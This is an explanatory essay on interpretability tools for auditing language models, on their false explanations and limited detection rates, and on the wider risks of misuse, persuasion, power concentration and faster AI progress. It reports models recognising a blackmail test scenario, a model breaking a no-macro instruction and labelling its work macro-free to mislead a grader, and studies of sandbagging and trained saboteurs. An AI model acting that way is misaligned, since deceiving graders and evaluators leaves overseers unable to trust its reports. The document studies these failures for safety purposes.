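Anthropic used this tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's explanations suggested that the model kept representing the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

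In another test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined and did not mention a test in its written reasoning, but the explanation of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Its good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of how it would act in a situation it believed to be real.

Because nobody can check directly what the model believed, the researchers tested whether the tool's readings changed as they should. They found that the tool reported fewer suspicions when they made the scenarios more realistic. It also flagged only two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were about designing evaluations.

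Auditors also used the tool on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one case, the model had used a macro despite an instruction not to, and had labelled its work macro-free. According to the tool's explanations, the model regarded the label as a way to mislead a grader. Anthropic's system card for the model also covers large-scale monitoring of activations during training.

### Explanations that add false details

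Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their explanations often contained false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, an explanation might name a source the text never mentioned. The explanations were right about the general theme more often than about the details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore treat the explanations as hypotheses to check by other means, as they did with the Russian answers.

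*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) identifies a reason for the false details. Training rewards explanations that contain enough information to rebuild the activation, but doesn't penalise false additions. If the explanation of the doctor's scan also claimed that the patient smoked, and the second model ignored that claim, the error would still be 0.02.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the autoencoders' explanations could be used to tell a true account of an activation from false ones. The true account won all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations. Against fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, it won only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%. An auditor could therefore be fairly sure that an explanation was about the right conversation and still not know whether to believe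 its claim that the model intended to deceive someone.

More training may not solve this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that performance on some auditing tests improved early in training and could then get worse. They did develop extensions that let the method use activations from several layers and positions, handle long transcripts better and produce fewer false claims.

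Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found that they matched or beat earlier interpretability methods on auditing tests. But an auditor also needs to know how far to trust each answer, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) found that the oracles' written confidence figures gave no useful signal.

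### Amodei's race and the problem of a clean result

Amodei argues that interpretability has to mature before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, and he considers it basically unacceptable for people to be ignorant of how such systems work. He says developers can't detect deception just by talking to a model, any more than they could identify a terrorist by asking. He hopes for a kind of brain scan that would reveal most of a model's faults, including any tendency to lie or seek power. In 2025 he expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years, but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

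He therefore called for more research, for rules requiring companies to disclose how they test their models, and for controls on chip exports to China, which he hoped would give democracies time to spare. He opposed requiring companies to inspect their models' internals, because the methods were too immature for a law to specify. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

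The benchmarks published in 2026 fall well short of that goal. Amodei wrote that researchers had found about 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the features found would be at most 3% of the total. Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem for an auditor who wants to show that a model has no dangerous tendencies than for one who is following up a particular suspicion. Showing that a model has no such tendencies is harder still when features have vague labels or change when researchers retrain the autoencoder.

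Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden objective. An audit detects 47% of these objectives, roughly the average for internal tools on the easiest models in *AuditBench*, and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden objective is

(0.1 × 0.53) / (0.1 × 0.53 + 0.9) = 5.6%

If an audit detects 47% of problems, a clean result only reduces the risk from 10% to 5.6%. An audit that detected 95% would reduce it to about 0.6%. Even 47% is a high estimate, because the agent in *AuditBench* knew there was something to find and had ten guesses.

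Success on planted flaws also may not carry over to flaws that arise on their own. Karvonen and colleagues raise this doubt in *Would this change your answer?*, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs changes a small and unusually readable part of a model. A deceptive tendency that developed gradually might be spread more widely through the model. Researchers can't yet measure how much harder it would be to find, because they have no collection of models that became deceptive without being deliberately trained to and whose objectives are known. Amodei acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in truly real-world scenarios. He blamed this partly on the inability to see inside models. The lack of evidence also leaves researchers with few cases on which to test their tools.

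According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah's mulligan also depends on the model not actively trying to deceive the tools. The post describes using interpretability during training to reward a model for reaching its answers in the right way, but warns that this could teach the model merely to appear to do so. Developers who did this would need to keep some tools out of training as an independent check.

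### The auditor's two hours

In most of these benchmarks, AI agents investigate and other language models often score the results. The benchmarks test whether internals improve an automated process, not whether they help the person who has to approve a release. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), however, used a team of human auditors, who looked for models that deliberately underperformed. The team never tried sparse autoencoders because training them for each model would have taken too long. After experiments in which they knew which models were underperforming, the authors still disagreed about whether autoencoders would have helped.

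The clearest evidence about what a person adds to an audit comes from one that examined only the models' behaviour, not their internals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two benign versions. An automated agent tested each model in about 2,100 conversations. Bowman, who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

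He classified all five correctly, which someone tossing a coin for each model would manage one time in 32. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually recognised sabotage in individual conversations, but this evidence disappeared when it combined them. Suppose that five conversations score 10 for sabotage and the other 2,095 score 2. The average is

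(5 × 10 + 2,095 × 2) / 2,100 = 2.02

which looks almost the same as a model that scores 2 every time. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself.

This was an easy case in that the saboteurs made no attempt to hide, but the benign models made it harder by misbehaving more than the versions of Claude that Anthropic sells. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent could have caught all three saboteurs unaided if the benign models had behaved as well as the commercial ones. As it was, someone who read only the agent's summaries would have approved two of the saboteurs. The audit strengthened Bowman's judgement because it gave him evidence to examine, whereas a verdict alone would have encouraged the over-reliance seen in other decisions made with AI.

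The same concern applies when AI models interpret activations and other AI models assess the results. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later Anthropic audit, points out that the evaluators came largely from the same model family as the model under test, so they may agree only because they share the same assumptions. A human reader is a more independent check, but not a complete one. Two hours for 2,100 conversations is about three seconds each, and there were five models, so the agent's scores largely determined what Bowman read.

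## Harms that more capable people could cause

An auditor who can read a model's internals might use that ability to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. But if interpretability works as well as its supporters hope, people could also misuse what they learn from models, manipulate others, gain power over those without access, or help AI advance faster than anyone can make it safe.

Interpretability has given people only modest new abilities so far, so there is little direct evidence of these harms. Most of the relevant evidence comes from people using chatbots in the ordinary way.

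### Misusing what a model has taught

Suppose the faint texture in lung scans predicts clots. The doctor could use it to treat patients early, but an insurer could use it to refuse them cover. Once someone has described the texture, neither needs the model. Similarly, a lawyer who had read Ludwig and Mullainathan's study of judges could advise a dangerous client to look well groomed.

The most serious worry is that models trained on DNA may represent dangerous biological facts that nobody yet knows. To cause harm with such a fact, someone would have to extract it from the model, understand it, and use it in a laboratory.

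*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much chatbots help with the laboratory work. It did not test interpretability. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading chatbots of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

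This result offers only limited reassurance, because too few people succeeded for the trial to estimate the effect of chatbots precisely. The researchers had planned the trial on the assumption that 40% would succeed with chatbots and 19% without. The result is compatible with chatbots reducing the chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. People with chatbots also tended to get further before they failed, and did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

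Chatbots helped much more with tasks on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with chatbots were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Hong and colleagues' trial used different tasks and measures, but together the two studies suggest that chatbots provide knowledge more readily than practical skill. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because laboratory techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

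Concepts extracted from a model would also be knowledge rather than practical skill, so a novice might gain little from them. An expert who has the skill and lacks only the idea could gain much more, but neither study tested experts. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and tools that automate laboratory work could help novices more.

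Methods for adjusting a model can also weaken its safeguards. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) note that precise editing could remove private data or dangerous knowledge from a model, but could also be used for censorship.

### Influencing other people

TalkTuner showed users what a chatbot had inferred about them and let them correct mistakes. A company could keep such inferences to itself and, for example, train a probe to detect loneliness, then steer the chatbot to be more affectionate towards lonely users so that they keep paying. Kim and colleagues, who want models to keep track of what their users know, acknowledge that what a model infers about its user can affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.

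Chatbots are already very persuasive without any of this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for positions on British policy in text conversations. The people they were trying to persuade rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared each effect with that of a chat about a neutral topic.

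| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

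The researchers got these results by prompting the AI to provide information. Its advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly couldn't tell when a claim was false.

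This explanation depends little on detailed knowledge of the individual. The experiments therefore give no reason to think that reading a chatbot's internal picture of its user would make it more persuasive, though they don't rule it out. Researchers could test this by giving some AI persuaders a probe's readings for the person they were talking to, and others the readings for somebody else. Any increase in persuasion with the correct readings would measure how much the information from the chatbot's internals helped.

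People also had trouble learning to persuade like the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues let 43 of the debaters practise against it, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, the debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. Go players learned from engines by adopting their ideas, but debaters can't learn to write 294 words in under a second, so in this case the power stays with whoever has the AI.

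A single conversation also had little lasting effect. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. A chatbot that someone talks to every day has many more chances to influence them.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a model's internals to study this kind of repeated contact. They found a steering vector that made Llama 3.1 70B more "relationship-seeking", so that it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. They added or subtracted different amounts of the vector to create five versions, from cold to very warm. More than 2,000 British adults each talked to one version every weekday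 for four weeks.

People with the warmer versions felt about 10 points more understood, out of 100, and about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. They did not find these versions more helpful. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. People grew sadder at the end of conversations as the month went on, and the conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

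Steering a model's activations can change how people feel about it. Kirk and colleagues chose steering because they could vary its strength smoothly and users could not easily override it with their own instructions. But a company that wanted a clingy chatbot could probably get one with a prompt, and the typical model released in 2025 was already somewhat relationship-seeking without any steering. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. This is weak evidence that knowing the user matters less than one might fear, although it concerns the model's appeal rather than its ability to persuade.

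### Who gains from access

To study a model's internals, people need its weights (the numbers it learned in training), enough computing power to run it, and expertise. Companies that develop the most powerful models have all three and usually don't release the weights, so they are likely to learn the most from studying these models.

Unequal access matters more when people are competing. If a rich hospital learns about the texture first, its patients benefit and patients elsewhere are no worse off than before. But if one political campaign learns to persuade voters better than its rival, the rival is worse off. In a contest, people with less access can lose influence even if they become more capable.

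Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. It could favour those who can best afford the strongest systems, such as large companies and governments. It could also favour the suppliers, even if every campaign had equal access, because suppliers can decide which positions their models can be used to argue for. The researchers add that cheap, widely available persuasion could instead help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

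Interpretability could strengthen AI suppliers' position if no one else could see and adjust what their models represent. Kim and colleagues want to spread understanding more widely. They point out that opaque technologies have often deepened social divides, and hope that models that can explain themselves will stop ordinary people from falling further behind. People who can follow what an AI system is doing may be less inclined to leave every decision to it, which would offer some protection against gradual disempowerment.

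Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the term in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people influence them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Businesses need workers, who then have money to spend, so businesses produce what workers want. Governments also need citizens who can pay taxes.

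If AI does most of people's work more cheaply, businesses and governments will have less reason to look after them, even if no AI system rebels. A state that gets its revenue from taxes on AI profits, for example, can ignore its citizens without losing that revenue. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation. People might stay comfortable but lose their influence over the economy or, in the worse case, become unable to afford necessities such as food and energy.

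Greater understanding helps only if people have a reason to use it. Suppose a firm pays someone to review an AI's decisions. For every 100 decisions, the review costs $8 and catches mistakes that would have cost the firm $5, so the firm would save $3 by dropping it. If clear explanations cut the cost of the review to $3, the firm would gain $2 by keeping it. But if a better model then made fewer mistakes, and the review caught only $2 worth, the firm would save $1 by dropping it. Explanations would keep people involved for longer, but not indefinitely.

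Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between power that a small group of people holds and power that passes to AI systems. The remedies for these two problems can conflict. A few experts with excellent interpretability tools might keep AI under human control while everyone else lost influence to those experts. Spreading the tools would reduce that inequality, but more people could then misuse them, and firms would still face pressure to automate.

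Nobody has shown that gradual disempowerment will happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled while AI still needed a lot of human help, people would keep much of the bargaining power that their help gives them.

### Understanding that speeds up AI

People who understand how a model works may be able to build a better one. If interpretability helps developers do this, more powerful AI could arrive before researchers know how to make it safe.

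The best-known example is H3 (short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos"), a 2022 alternative to the transformer, the design behind most language models. Transformers compare each word in a text with the others, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, H3 avoids much of this computation and can therefore handle longer texts. Its designers drew on Anthropic's research into induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. The designers of Hyena, which built on H3, wrote that their work "would not have been possible" without research that included studies of how transformers work.

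Bereska and Gavves also credit interpretability with some efficiency gains inspired by the logit lens, and with discoveries about scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with size and data. The scaling law example seems doubtful, since researchers can find these laws by training models of different sizes and comparing their errors, without looking inside them.

In the discussion below the case study, one researcher replied that, as far as he knew, no such advance had contributed to a leading model. Clever additions to a network's structure have often stopped helping once developers trained larger models. Another participant said that interpretability had done just as little for safety, and that more papers had used it to improve models than to make them safer. These examples and arguments are several years old, so they are weak evidence of what developers have since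 learned with much better tools.

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) thought that interpretability would probably speed up AI progress more as it became more useful for safety, though they expected the balance between the two to vary from one piece of work to another. If so, interpretability's small effect on progress may only reflect how little it could do at the time. One contributor to their post thought that aligning AI would require researchers to understand language models well enough to write one by hand, and that this level of understanding would carry a high risk of massive gains in AI's abilities.

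Publication can still be worthwhile if it speeds up AI, so long as it speeds up safety research more. What matters is

time to spare = time until dangerous AI − time needed to make it safe

Suppose dangerous AI is 60 months away and safety research needs 66 months, a shortfall of 6 months. A published result brings the AI forward by 6 months, to 54. If the result also saves safety researchers 10 months, the shortfall falls to 56 − 54 = 2 months, so publishing helped. If it saves them only 4 months, the shortfall grows to 62 − 54 = 8 months.

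People disagree largely about which case is more likely. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thinks a large, open field is worth some acceleration, and that researchers do better to choose projects carefully than to worry about publishing them. A blogger quoted by one commenter would accept AI arriving six months earlier in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models. Others think the insights will mostly benefit AI developers, because improving models is easier than making them safe and many more people are working on improving them.

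Stephen Casper, another contributor, pointed out that methods for making models more interpretable often make them perform worse. This is a reason to worry less about publishing those methods, but it doesn't apply to discoveries about why existing models work so well.

### What the safeguards would cost

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend that researchers publish low-risk results widely but first show risky ones to a few trusted people and organisations. Nate Soares, a safety researcher, would go further and create a community whose members share results freely with one another and promise not to use them to build more powerful AI.

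Secrecy would slow the research it was meant to protect, because software tools improve when thousands of people use them, report faults and make small changes. Outsiders can also check public tools, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Evo 2's feature for viral DNA. A trusted circle would probably leave out independent researchers and newcomers, and so make access more unequal.

Risky results are also hard to identify in advance. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a small number of publications to have most of the impact, so a researcher who has safely published several minor results has learned little about whether a major one will be safe. Casper suggests that if work is too dangerous to publish, it may often be better not to do it. That would avoid leaks, but safety researchers would lose what they could have learned from the work.

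Controlled access would restrict the models and tools instead of the papers. A company could keep its weights private, let approved researchers examine selected features, and block dangerous requests from everyone else. The approved researchers would see only what the company chose to show them, which would make its claims harder to check. Monitoring requests would also reduce users' privacy. The controls might not work well, either. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the chatbots' safeguards. Controlled access also would not restrict models whose weights are already public, such as Llama and Gemma.

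Researchers could also favour work that helps defenders more than attackers. One participant in the discussion of H3 suggested studying what models value instead of how transformers work in general, because findings about values would be less useful for building stronger models. Another replied that such targeted research could miss problems nobody had thought to look for. In biology, defenders could use a newly discovered sign of danger to screen DNA samples, but publishing it might tell an attacker what to build or how to avoid detection.

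Limiting how much and how fast a chatbot can write may be a defence against AI persuasion that doesn't need interpretability. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, these limits removed the AI's advantage over the trained debaters, but they also lowered people's ratings of how much they had learned from the conversation by about 12 points out of 100. Companies could impose such limits on their own chatbots, but a campaign running an open model on its own computers could ignore them.
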